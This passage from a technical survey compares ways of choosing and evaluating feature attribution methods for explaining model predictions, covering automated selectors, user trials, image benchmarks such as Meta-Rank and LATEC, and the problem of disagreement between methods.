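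However, the users were simulated. Each one's preferences were a weighted sum of the same quality metrics, plus noise, which is the kind of pattern the algorithm is built to learn. Real people may care about things that none of the metrics measure. AlignXAI also needed 10 to 20 comparisons for each prediction in its training data to achieve most of its gains, which would soon become tedious for a person.

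AutoXAI's first step has a different weakness, because users may not know which type of explanation would answer their question. Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, propose letting users type their question and having a language model pass it to a suitable technique, such as one that highlights part of a medical image or one that finds similar past cases. They have not yet tested whether this helps users. The proposal also wouldn't settle which attribution method to use for the highlighting.

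Other selectors reuse the results of earlier comparisons. One, a different program also called AutoXAI, chooses among techniques for explaining whole models. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, it finds the past dataset most similar to the new one and picks the technique that did best there on the user's chosen metrics. Its choice matched the best technique on 19 of 21 datasets, while always using the same technique worked on only five to seven. It isn't clear that this would work as well for attributions of single predictions, which depend on the model as much as on the data, since two networks trained on similar tables of applicants can have quite different slopes.

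*iSee* (2024) stores past explanation projects instead of scores. The designer of a new system describes what its users need, and iSee retrieves and adapts what worked in similar projects. The designer then tests the result with some of those users and revises it until it meets their needs, and iSee adds the finished project to its collection. This makes iSee's recommendations less dependent on metrics, but their quality is limited by the quality of the projects in the collection.

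### Rules based on the data

A few reliable rules could save an analyst from running a search at all. Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, looked for such rules for models based on decision trees. They tested six methods:

- LIME
- LSurro, which also fits a simple model near each observation
- Kernel SHAP
- Sampling SHAP, another way to estimate Shapley values
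- Tree SHAP, which computes Shapley values from the structure of the trees
- Tree Interpreter, which follows an observation down the tree and records how the prediction changes at each split

The researchers generated 24 datasets with two features. The outcome depended equally on both features in half of the datasets and only on the first feature in the rest. They set the correlation between the features to 0, 0.1, 0.9 or 1, and flipped 0%, 25% or 50% of the outcomes to add noise. They trained shallow trees on 1,000 observations from each dataset and compared the attributions with the importance each feature should have had.

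No method matched the correct values on average. LIME and LSurro gave too much weight to the irrelevant feature. Tree Interpreter was the most sensitive to noise. The SHAP methods gave nearly identical results, but they gave more weight to one of two equally important features. LSurro was the most stable method on these datasets despite its error, so putting a high weight on stability when choosing a method can be risky.

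Ayad and colleagues give the following advice:

- If the data contain irrelevant features, avoid LIME and LSurro.
- If the data are very noisy, avoid Tree Interpreter.
- Among the SHAP methods, use Sampling SHAP or Tree SHAP, because they are faster than Kernel SHAP.

The last recommendation is the safest, since it relies only on the SHAP methods agreeing with one another. The first two have the same weakness as the Jagged Boundary experiment, because the correct values describe the data and not the trained tree. When half the outcomes are flipped, there is nothing to learn, and the trees were only 48% to 58% accurate. One of them relied entirely on the supposedly irrelevant second feature. Tree Interpreter's sensitivity to noise may therefore be partly due to trees that had fitted the noise. Correlation causes a similar problem. When the features had a correlation of 0.9, the second feature's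 correct importance was 0.9, although the tree trained on the noise-free data did not use that feature.

The study was also meant to examine class imbalance, where one outcome is much more common than the other. But its 24 datasets are listed as differing only in rule, noise and correlation, and its advice doesn't cover imbalance.

Four real datasets, three of them imbalanced, gave less consistent results. LIME was the most stable method on German credit data and the least stable on US census data, though the differences were small. On the credit data, LIME shared only six of its top ten features with the SHAP methods. The figures for how many features each method needs are hard to interpret, because for five of the methods on the census data, one feature is enough for 90% accuracy, yet five features give only 7% to 10%. The study gives stronger evidence that data properties affect attributions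 than that its rules will pick the right method.

### Letting users decide

*Visual Analytics for Guiding Feature Attribution Method Selection* (Silva, IJCAI 2025) proposes testing methods in stages. The analyst first checks whether a method is faithful to the model, then whether its explanations are robust and readable, and finally whether they help their intended users. Unlike a weighted sum, this order doesn't let high stability make up for poor faithfulness. In the earlier example, an analyst who required a faithfulness of at least 0.75 would reject method B, however stable it was.

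Silva also built a Python library that displays the methods' results side by side. Ten people tried it and said it gave them enough information to choose a method, or to make a shortlist for an expert to choose from. The paper doesn't report whether they chose well. Silva names two unsolved problems: there are too many methods and metrics to test every combination, and metrics within the same stage can conflict.

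For the final stage, researchers can show people some explanations and then ask them to predict what the model will do in new cases. If they have learned how the model works from the explanations, they should predict better than people who saw none.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran such trials with 1,150 people recruited online. Participants saw images with the model's predictions and, in most groups, a heatmap from one of six attribution methods. After every five examples, they predicted the model's output for seven new images without heatmaps. The researchers hid the heatmaps at this point because a heatmap could give away the answer without teaching anything about the model. They scored each method by its *utility*:

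$$\text{Utility} = \frac{P(\text{correct prediction after training with explanations})}{P(\text{correct prediction after training without explanations})}$$

The table shows the overall result of three rounds for each of three tasks. A score above 1 means the explanations helped. In the first task, a model used the background to tell huskies from wolves. In the second, a model classified leaves that are hard for non-experts to tell apart. In the third, a model often confused two species of fox.

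| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from a network's internal layers, was the most useful method for spotting the reliance on backgrounds. On the leaves, only the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were significantly better than no explanation. No method helped on the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows which parts of an image the model uses but not what it detects there. A heatmap can reveal that the model uses the snow, but if it highlights the ears of both foxes, people still don't know which difference in the ears matters.

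In Colin and colleagues' comparison, methods that did well on a removal test did not help people more. The relationship was weak and, if anything, negative, and some of the least useful methods were among the most faithful. In Yeh and colleagues' small trial, the explanation with the lowest infidelity helped most, but they had tailored it to the task. Colin and colleagues' comparison can't isolate the effect of faithfulness either, because the methods' heatmaps also look different, and people might learn more from a slightly less faithful map that is easier to read.

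In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), Baer, Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by varying only correctness. They drew wavy lines in which a hidden peak or valley determined the class, and told 200 participants that an AI had classified them. A heatmap either covered the peak or valley completely or was shifted so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it was in the right place. Each participant saw one level of correctness, practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more with the heatmap still visible.

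| Correctness of the heatmap | Average accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Participants' accuracy fell clearly when heatmap correctness dropped from 85% to 70%, but a further drop to 55% made no meaningful difference. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Even with perfect heatmaps, many participants stayed close to the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, and only 14 of 51 could correctly describe the pattern that determined the class.

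The two trials suggest that metrics are more useful for rejecting bad methods than for choosing between good ones. People learn almost nothing from a badly misplaced explanation, but a small lead in faithfulness may make no difference to them. AutoXAI's weighted sum gives a gain of 0.05 the same weight whatever the starting score, so it can rank a method higher for an improvement no user would notice. However, Baer and colleagues used no real model or attribution method, and a correctness of 85% in their experiment doesn't correspond to any particular score on a removal test.

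A trial is also affordable. Colin and colleagues estimate that testing one method on one task costs about $50. But they recruited non-experts, and they acknowledge that the best explanation for a novice may not be the best for an expert. The lender would therefore need to recruit its own loan officers as participants.

Predicting the model's output may also be the wrong test for some users. A rejected applicant mostly wants to know what would change the decision. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) therefore tests whether people can predict the model's output and whether they can work out how to change it. How well people predicted the output depended heavily on the data. Those who reasoned from feature attributions were right about half the time for mushrooms, but about three quarters of the time for wine quality.

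## Does a ranking of methods hold for other data, models and tests?

Several research groups, working mostly with image classifiers, have found that the ranking of attribution methods often changes when the data, the model or the test changes. A lender can safely rely on a published benchmark instead of running its own comparison only if the ranking stays much the same across such changes.

### One kind of test in 26 settings

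Duan and colleagues built the Meta-Rank benchmark, which covers eight attribution methods, six network designs and four image datasets (aerial views, food, scenes, and the everyday objects of ImageNet). They ran a removal test on 13 combinations of network and dataset, once removing the most relevant pixels first and once removing the least relevant first. This gave 26 test cases, each with its own ranking of the eight methods.

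To compare rankings, they used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They called correlations above 0.8 strong. The comparisons below use three of the networks on three of the datasets.

| What changed between the two rankings | Strong correlations |
|---|---|
| The network | 2 of 18 |
| The dataset | 5 of 18 |
| The removal order | 0 of 9 |

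Some methods ranked very differently depending on the network or dataset. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs, was the worst method for one network on ImageNet but did much better for two others. Guided backpropagation did well for one network on ImageNet but was third from last for the same network design on a food dataset.

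The threshold of 0.8 is strict, however. If the top method of eight drops to fifth place and the others keep their order, the correlation falls to 0.76. A correlation of about 0.74 between two rankings of eight methods would be unlikely to arise by chance, but it wouldn't count as strong here. The table therefore shows that rankings rarely stay almost the same from one setting to another, though they may still be related.

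For one network trained on aerial photographs, the ranking did stay stable within a single training run. The order after 200 rounds was almost the same as after 100 or 150, and only slightly different from the order after 50. A lender who trains the same model a little longer probably doesn't need to repeat the whole comparison.

ROAD, which makes the removed pixels harder to see, didn't produce more consistent rankings when Duan and colleagues tried it on four test cases. They found no strong correlations. Even the correlation of 0.61 that Rong and colleagues reported between the two removal orders would not count as "strong" on this scale.

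### Merging the rankings through log-odds

Duan and colleagues respond to the inconsistency by merging all 26 rankings into one. For each pair of methods $p$ and $q$, they calculate $P_{pq}$, the share of test cases in which $p$ beats $q$. They then look for scores $\kappa$ whose differences match the log-odds of winning:

$$\kappa_p - \kappa_q = \log\frac{P_{pq}}{1 - P_{pq}}$$

If two methods each win 13 of the 26 cases, the log-odds are 0. With natural logarithms, 20 wins out of 26 give $\log(20/6) = 1.20$, and 25 wins give 3.22.

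Eight methods form 28 pairs, which give 28 equations for eight scores, and these equations are usually inconsistent. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each in 20 of 26 cases. The first two equations imply that A is 2.40 ahead of C, but the third gives a gap of 1.20. A least-squares fit gives scores of 0.80 for A, 0 for B and $-0.80$ for C.

| Method | Meta-Rank score |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2.32 |
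| Integrated Gradients | 2.07 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.08 |
| Plain gradient | -0.05 |
| LRP | -0.22 |
| Guided backpropagation | -0.26 |
| Guided Grad-CAM (guided backpropagation multiplied by Grad-CAM) | -0.97 |
| Deconvolution (a gradient method that passes back only positive signals) | -3.97 |

The scores add up to zero, as they would in a least-squares fit. A negative score therefore means only that a method did worse than the average of the eight methods compared. Adding another weak method would raise the scores of the rest.

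If one method beats another in every case, $P_{pq}$ is 1, the log-odds are infinite, and no finite scores can satisfy the equation. This seems to have happened here. If the scores come from a least-squares fit with natural logarithms, no method can score below $-2.82$ on 26 cases when all the log-odds are finite, but Deconvolution scores $-3.97$. It probably lost every case to at least one other method, and the calculation used some large number in place of infinity.

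The number used in place of infinity can affect the top of the table too. In such a fit, an eighth of each log-odds value goes into a method's score, and the top two methods are only 0.25 apart. If only one of them beat Deconvolution in all 26 cases, using 6 instead of 4 for infinity could change the winner. A common remedy is to add half a win to each side, which turns 26 wins out of 26 into odds of 53 to 1.

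A merged ranking also depends on which cases go into it. Ten of the 26 cases use aerial photographs and only four use scenes, so the ranking favours methods that work well on aerial photographs. Merging can cancel only the biases that differ between cases. Every case here uses the same kind of removal test, so a wide range of cases may not cancel the bias that comes from removing pixels, although Duan and colleagues expect it to. On tabular data, Han and colleagues found that gradient times input and its relatives do best when a test sets features to zero. The top three methods in Meta-Rank all belong to that family, so the choice of test may explain part of their lead.

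### Twenty metrics at once

Klein and colleagues varied the test as well as the data and the model. Their benchmark, LATEC, applies 17 methods and 20 metrics to images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, which represent an object as points on its surface. For each type of data, they used three datasets and three network designs, including a transformer, which uses attention to relate parts of the input. Some methods work only on certain networks or data, so they tested 7,560 combinations of dataset, network, method and metric, scoring 50 observations for each.

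They first checked whether metrics for the same quality, such as faithfulness, rank a method more consistently than chance. They used Levene's test, which compares variances, to see whether the ranks were significantly less spread out than random ones. On images, this was true in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and ScoreCAM (a relative of Grad-CAM). It was true in a large majority of cases for Kernel SHAP, DeepSHAP and Expected Gradients. The test can miss real agreement because each quality has at most 11 metrics. High agreement also doesn't mean a method is good, since most faithfulness metrics ranked Kernel SHAP near the bottom.

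A method's faithfulness ranking can change with the size of the image regions that the metric removes. Occlusion, which scores an image by covering one large patch at a time, ranked third of 17 methods on a metric that also removes patches, but 16th on one that removes much smaller groups of pixels.

Klein and colleagues therefore propose using many metrics and combining them in four steps:

1. For each metric, dataset and network, take the median of a method's standardised scores over the observations.
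2. Average these medians over the datasets and networks.
3. Rank the methods on each metric.
4. Report each method's mean and median rank, with the standard deviation of its ranks across metrics.

Medians limit the effect of a few extreme scores, and ranks let metrics with different units count equally. The standard deviation shows how much the metrics disagree, which Meta-Rank's single score does not. However, the second step removes any differences between datasets and networks by averaging before the ranking begins.

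Expected Gradients did best overall. It averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines drawn from the data, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a single baseline. The table gives its average rank among the methods that worked in each setting.

| Data and networks | Methods compared | Faithfulness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, convolutional networks | 14 | 1 | 2 |
| Images, transformers | 17 | 1 | 1.5 |
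| 3D scans, convolutional networks | 14 | 5.5 | 1 |
| 3D scans, transformers | 17 | 1 | 1 |
| Point clouds, non-transformer networks | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Point clouds, transformers | 14 | 7 | 6 |

Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients as a first choice in many situations. The table supports this for images and scans, but on point clouds Expected Gradients was average at best and came last for faithfulness on two of the three network designs. None of the 18 earlier studies they reviewed included the method, so no one could have chosen it from those studies' rankings.

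The rankings of LIME and Kernel SHAP also changed with the type of data. Both did poorly on images and better on point clouds. This is hard to interpret because both methods used only ten samples per explanation, far too few to estimate separate scores for the roughly 200 patches of an image. Yet LIME had the best average faithfulness rank of all 14 methods on point clouds, where it used the same ten samples to score about a thousand points. This casts some doubt on how well the metrics measure faithfulness on point clouds.

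### Why the two benchmarks seem to disagree

Klein and colleagues report that, within one type of data, the rankings in their LATEC benchmark usually carry over to other datasets and networks, with LRP and the relatives of Grad-CAM as the main exceptions. This appears to contradict Meta-Rank, but Meta-Rank compares rankings from a single test, while LATEC compares average ranks across many metrics. Averaging removes much of the variation, so the average can be stable even when the ranking from each metric isn't.

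An average ranking that is stable within one benchmark may still not match the ranking in another. Meta-Rank and LATEC have six methods in common, and both use ImageNet and the same collection of aerial photographs. Gradient times input is first in Meta-Rank but tenth of 14 for faithfulness in LATEC's results for images and convolutional networks. Guided backpropagation is last of the six shared methods in Meta-Rank but third of the six in LATEC. The correlation between the two orders of the six methods is only about 0.35, though six methods are too few for a precise estimate.

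Other results haven't transferred either. Hooker and colleagues found that some ways of combining noisy gradients, including VarGrad, did far better than a random ranking, but Klein and colleagues found no substantial gain in faithfulness from SmoothGrad or VarGrad.

The metrics agreed most closely on complexity, but the agreement is misleading because all three complexity metrics treat each pixel separately. On images, they all ranked LRP as the simplest method and Grad-CAM as fairly complex, even though Grad-CAM highlights compact patches. Averaging over more metrics with the same flaw would not correct this ranking.

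### Testing the metrics with dummy explanations

Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, tested whether 14 metrics can detect explanations that are bad by design. They applied the metrics to nine real explanation methods and three dummy methods that ignore the model: random scores, an edge detector, and a smooth blob in the centre of every image. They used 2,000 images from ImageNet with two networks and 2,000 from CIFAR-10 with one.

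None of the faithfulness metrics consistently ranked all three dummy explanations near the bottom. Two removal tests ranked random scores highly on one network design. Another metric, which measures whether the model's confidence rises steadily as more important features are added, ranked the central blob best or worst depending on the dataset.

The dummy blob might do well because photographs often show their subject in the centre, so it may cover the right pixels. Random scores might do well because they scatter the removed pixels over the whole image, which can disrupt a network's predictions even if those pixels don't matter. Hooker and colleagues saw accuracy collapse this way when they deleted pixels at random. A removal test can then give a good score to a map that damages the image efficiently but doesn't identify what the model uses.

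Metrics for other qualities have different weaknesses. The central blob never changes, so it gets the best possible score on two of the three robustness metrics. Random scores can pass a randomisation test simply because they change every time.

Stassin and colleagues also repeated the faithfulness tests with four ways of filling removed pixels: black, white, and two kinds of random value. For one removal test, the method rankings from different fills sometimes had a Kendall correlation below 0.2. Only one metric ranked the methods in nearly the same order with every fill. Stassin and colleagues recommend repeating faithfulness tests with several fill values.

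Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) tested 14 methods on eight datasets in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* and concluded that different fills mostly give redundant results. On ImageNet, for example, replacing pixels with a constant or with a blurred value gave correlations of 0.83 to 0.92 for most removal tests. This seems to contradict what Stassin and colleagues found, but Gevaert and colleagues calculated each correlation across images, one method at a time, and then averaged over methods. A high value therefore means that two versions of a test give similar results about which images a method explains well. Stassin and colleagues measured whether the versions rank the methods similarly, so their result is more relevant to choosing a method.

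Gevaert and colleagues also directly compared DeepLIFT with DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT over several reference images and takes much more computing. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP did better on 60% to 80% of images by most metrics. On CIFAR-10 the difference was much smaller, and on handwritten digits DeepLIFT did better on most images by almost every metric. A lender who chose DeepSHAP because of its ImageNet results could be using more computing to get worse explanations.

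They conclude that each user should run a small benchmark on their own data, in four steps:

1. Choose a simple control, such as random scores.
2. Try many metrics on a few images, then keep those that rank the methods consistently and don't duplicate one another.
3. Use a statistical test to find the methods that clearly beat the control.
4. Compare the best few in pairs, and weigh how often one wins against how much it costs to run.

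In their ImageNet example, a pilot with 64 images was enough to choose the metrics. In the final comparison, Grad-CAM did better than DeepSHAP on most of the remaining metrics and needed much less computation, but it did much worse on two, so the procedure narrowed the choice without settling it. The procedure's second step also has a weakness, because a metric can be consistently wrong, as the complexity metrics were. Adding dummy methods like those of Stassin and colleagues to the pilot would catch some of these metrics.

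### Ranking networks instead of methods

Conversely, in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (2026), Elangovan and Ting found that the order of three networks, ranked by how stable their explanations were, depended on the attribution method.

The researchers trained the networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, such as pneumonia and tuberculosis. Each network started with layers already trained on ImageNet. These layers stayed fixed in the first phase and were trained further in the second. The researchers made heatmaps with LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, two relatives of Grad-CAM, and compared those from the two phases on 2,430 X-rays that all three networks had classified correctly both times. They measured stability as the area highlighted in both heatmaps divided by the area highlighted in either.

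| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 is the most stable network under LayerCAM, while DenseNet201 is the most stable under Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 is clearly last under both, so part of the ranking carries over, although Elangovan and Ting describe the change as a complete reversal. Their significance tests reflect variation between X-rays, so they don't establish whether the order would be the same if the networks were retrained.

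In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) instead kept the attribution method, SHAP, fixed and compared different models. The study trained four tree-based models and one linear model, a logistic regression, on each of 24 datasets, then compared their attributions for the cases that all five put in the same class (68% of cases on average). Across 93,510 comparisons, the average rank correlation was 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and the linear one.

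On US census data, a tree model's attributions emphasised marital status, relationship and occupation, whereas a linear model's emphasised education, sex and age. Someone auditing the system for sex discrimination might therefore reach different conclusions depending on which model the operator chose.

These models predicted the same classes but may have assigned them different probabilities. One may have given a person a 51% chance of a high income and another 99%, and SHAP scores reflect such differences. The study also used different SHAP algorithms for the tree and linear models, which could account for part of the gap. With LIME, on five of the datasets, the gap between the two kinds of pair shrank from 0.261 to 0.078.

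Thackshanaramana argues that the type of model is the main cause, citing a control in which two versions of one tree model, trained with different random seeds, had a correlation of exactly 1. But that model's default settings involve no random sampling, so the control probably compared two identical models. In another experiment, two neural networks had an average correlation of 0.552, hardly more than the 0.525 between linear and tree models. Models of the same type can disagree nearly as much as models of different types.

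The study helps explain why rankings of attribution methods change, although it didn't test whether one method ranks above another. Two models can reach the same decision in different ways, and a method may describe one model more faithfully than the other.

### Merge the rankings, or stop looking for a general one?

One response to this variation is to merge as many rankings as possible. A merged ranking shows which method wins most often across a given collection of settings. This is useful to a software company that has to choose one default method for customers whose data it will never see. Merging also reduces the random error in any single ranking.

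The other response is to stop looking for a general ranking and test each use case separately, as Gevaert and colleagues advise. If a method does better on one kind of data for a systematic reason, averaging across kinds of data removes the information that a user of that data needs. We should expect some variation of this kind, because the no-free-lunch theorem implies that no single explanation of a curved model suits every neighbourhood.

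Elangovan and Ting add that we can't tell from a merged score which of two conflicting results should guide a decision. In their figures, the rule for merging changes which network ranks first. If we average the two overlaps, InceptionV3 scores higher, at 0.710 to 0.695. If we take each network's worse result, DenseNet201 scores higher, at 0.690 to 0.643. The second rule suits a hospital that can't control which heatmap its doctors will see, but the data don't show that everyone should use it.

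The choice between these responses depends largely on whether the differences between settings are real or random. Researchers could find out by training the same network several times from different starting points and ranking the methods on new images each time. If the order stays the same within each setting but differs between settings, the differences are real and merging hides them. If the order changes as much within a setting as between settings, merging is the better response. In Meta-Rank, rankings were stable along one training run, which suggests that the differences are at least partly real. But versions of a network from the same run have much in common, so stable rankings across separate runs would be stronger evidence.

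A more practical test would leave out one dataset and network at a time. Researchers would merge the rankings from all the other settings, pick the top method, and measure how far it falls short of the best method in the setting they left out. They could compare that loss with the loss from choosing a method through a small pilot on the new data. The size of the loss matters more than the rank correlation, because two methods that swap places may be almost tied. On one of the networks that Stassin and colleagues used, all the real methods had very similar faithfulness ranks. Klein and colleagues have published all 378,000 of their scores, so much of this test would need no new experiments. It would still need a metric that reliably ranks dummy explanations last, because otherwise it would only show how well one flawed score predicts another.

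In a similar comparison of techniques that explain whole models, a selector that reused results from the most similar past dataset did much better than always using the same technique. If this also holds for attribution methods, a benchmark would be most useful for finding past cases similar to a new one, and its overall winner would matter less.

Few of these image benchmarks closely match the lender's data, which are a table of applicants. The lender could reasonably use the benchmarks to rule out a method such as Deconvolution, which does worse than the others in almost every comparison, but it would have to compare the remaining methods on its own model.

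## Does agreement between methods show that they are right?

A lender that runs several methods on its own model may be tempted to trust the ones that agree. *XALIGN* (2026), a paper on a visual tool for comparing explanations, treats such agreement as a practical sign that an explanation is robust. On German credit data, it found that Tree SHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME showed similar patterns for features such as the size and duration of the loan. GALE's developers likewise interpreted the small distances it gave between LIME and SHAP as strong consensus.

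### How often methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. All but one thought they could not directly compare scores from different methods. They looked instead at whether the methods picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs.

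The researchers turned these answers into six measures. The simplest, *feature agreement*, is the share of top features that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{FeatureAgreement} = \frac{|T_a \cap T_b|}{k}$$

Here $T_a$ and $T_b$ are the $k$ features with the largest absolute scores in each explanation. *Rank agreement* counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, *sign agreement* only if it has the same sign, and *signed rank agreement* only if both position and sign match. The other two measures compare the order of any features the user chooses. They are Spearman's rank correlation and *pairwise rank agreement*, which is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

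For applicant A, with $k = 2$, the measures give the following results.

| Methods compared | Feature | Rank | Sign | Signed rank | Pairwise rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient and Shapley values | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Gradient and gradient times input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input and Shapley values | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Feature agreement is always 1 here because the model has only two features. One of Krishna and colleagues' experiments has a milder version of this problem. It compares the top five features on COMPAS, a dataset of 4,937 criminal defendants that has seven features in total. Two random lists of five out of seven features share at least three, and their feature agreement averages 0.71. That is close to 0.75, the threshold below which the researchers call a disagreement non-trivial.

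The experiments compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for several defendants. The methods sometimes disagreed more on the German credit data, which has 20 features. On both datasets, they disagreed at least as much for the neural network as for a logistic regression.

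On news articles, where each word is a feature, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Random rankings would score about 0.02 on texts of that length, so the methods agreed only slightly more than chance.

For photographs, agreement depended on which methods were compared. LIME and Kernel SHAP scored the same large regions of each image, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and their correlation was 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the regions may explain the difference. However, the two comparisons also involve different methods, and Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad disagreed on tables too.

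The researchers then showed 25 people, 12 of whom had taken part in the interviews, five pairs of conflicting explanations for COMPAS predictions. When participants saw a conflict, they chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the cases where it was an option, and gradient times input in 7%. The most common reasons they gave were that a method had better theory or was newer (33%), that its explanation matched intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%).

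It is risky to judge explanations by whether they match intuition, because an explanation that exposes a fault in the model will often look wrong. One participant, however, noticed that gradient times input emphasised age and race, and took this as a possible sign of biased data.

Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Half of them relied on personal rules of thumb, 36% had no clear way to decide, and only 14% suggested measuring faithfulness. According to the 2026 review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, doctors also have no principled way to choose between conflicting heatmaps, because they have no known correct explanation to compare them with.

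### The case for consensus

Agreement can be strong evidence that methods are right if they make independent mistakes. Suppose two methods each identify a model's most important feature correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are spread evenly over 19 other features. Both are right 49% of the time, but they pick the same wrong feature less than 0.5% of the time. So when they agree, they are right about 99% of the time.

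Combining attributions relies on the same idea. If $m$ methods estimate the same quantity, each with an error of variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$, the error of their average has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1 - \rho}{m}\right)$$

With five methods and independent errors, averaging removes 80% of the variance.

Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues (2023), in *AGREE*, go further and give more weight to methods that agree with the others. For each observation, AGREE does the following:

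1. It converts every method's scores to ranks, which removes differences in scale.
2. It measures how well each pair of methods agrees.
3. It averages each method's agreement with the others to get a confidence score for that method.
4. It averages the ranks, weighting each method by its confidence.

Suppose three methods rank income 1st, 1st and 4th, with confidence scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The plain average rank is 2, but the average weighted by confidence is 1.43.

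The second step can use any of Krishna and colleagues' measures, or a new one called *case alignment*. To compare methods $A$ and $B$ on an applicant $q$, case alignment finds the five applicants whose explanations under $A$ are most similar to $q$'s, then checks whether $B$ also gives them explanations similar to $q$'s:

$$\text{CaseAlign} = \frac{\sum_{c}\big(1 - D_A(q,c)\big)\,a_B(q,c)}{\sum_{c}\big(1 - D_A(q,c)\big)}, \qquad a_B(q,c) = 1 - \frac{D_B(q,c) - D_{\min}}{D_{\max} - D_{\min}}$$

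The sums run over the five neighbours $c$. $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the distances between explanations under methods A and B, and $D_{\min}$ and $D_{\max}$ are the distances to the nearest and farthest cases under B. A value of 1 means the methods agree fully about which applicants are alike.

On film reviews with 500 features, feature agreement often fell almost to zero as the number of features rose, while case alignment stayed fairly stable. Pirie and colleagues count this as an advantage. But case alignment compares only distances, so, like GALE, it cannot detect when a method swaps every applicant's income and savings scores. Such a method would keep its full confidence score.

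To test AGREE, the researchers trained neural networks on eight datasets and combined the attributions of five methods. They used the combined ranks as feature weights in a *nearest-neighbour* predictor, which relies on the five most similar past cases. Better weights should help it find more relevant cases. AGREE matched or beat a plain average of the ranks on seven of the eight datasets for explanations of single predictions, but it brought no real improvement for explanations averaged over a whole dataset.

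This is weak evidence that agreement indicates correctness. The nearest-neighbour predictor is a different model that does better when the weights reflect what predicts the true outcome, even if the original network relied on something else. The count of seven also includes ties.

Averaging is also a problem when the methods compute different quantities. The gradient, gradient times input and Shapley values for applicant A average to $(0.2, 1.33)$, which doesn't measure any of the three things that the separate methods measure. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* combines explanations by weighing several quality metrics, so a method doesn't gain influence merely by resembling the others, but the result is only as good as the metrics.

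### Methods that are wrong together

The case for consensus fails if methods share their errors. If the two methods in the example always made the same mistakes, they would always agree but still be right only 70% of the time. If the second method copied the first in a random half of cases and worked independently in the rest, they would be right in about 80% of the cases where they agreed. Shared errors also limit the benefit of averaging. With an error correlation of 0.8, averaging five methods leaves 84% of a single method's error variance, and adding more methods cannot bring it below 80%.

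Attribution methods can share errors for many reasons. In Krishna and colleagues' experiments on tabular data, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with Integrated Gradients. Han and colleagues derived the same groups from the neighbourhoods the methods use. The outcome of a vote can therefore depend on which methods are included. For applicant A, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME all rank income first, while gradient times input, occlusion and Integrated Gradients, each with a baseline of zero, all rank savings first.

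Methods that share a baseline can also all give zero attribution to a feature that affects the model's output. The lender's model scores an applicant with no savings one point below an otherwise identical applicant with average savings. But when the baseline is zero, gradient times input, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all give the first applicant's savings an attribution of exactly zero. This gives a loan officer the wrong impression that the lack of savings didn't hurt the application.

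Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, found a similar effect within a single family of methods. They studied a neural network that marks flooded areas in satellite radar images. To explain a prediction, they replaced one patch of the image at a time. They then measured how much the network's probability of water fell, on average, in the area it had marked as water outside that patch. They kept the network and the procedure fixed and varied what they put in the patch.

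| Replacement for the patch | What the patch then resembles | What the explanation emphasises |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest value in the image channel | water | mostly land |
| Average value of land | land | depends on the scene |
| Random value typical of the surroundings | usually land | depends on the scene |
| Patch from another image | usually land | depends on the scene |
| The same pixels, shuffled | neither, if the patch contains both | the edges of the water |

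Patch size also mattered. Large patches gave higher scores but blurred small rivers into their surroundings, so the same stretch of river could get different scores.

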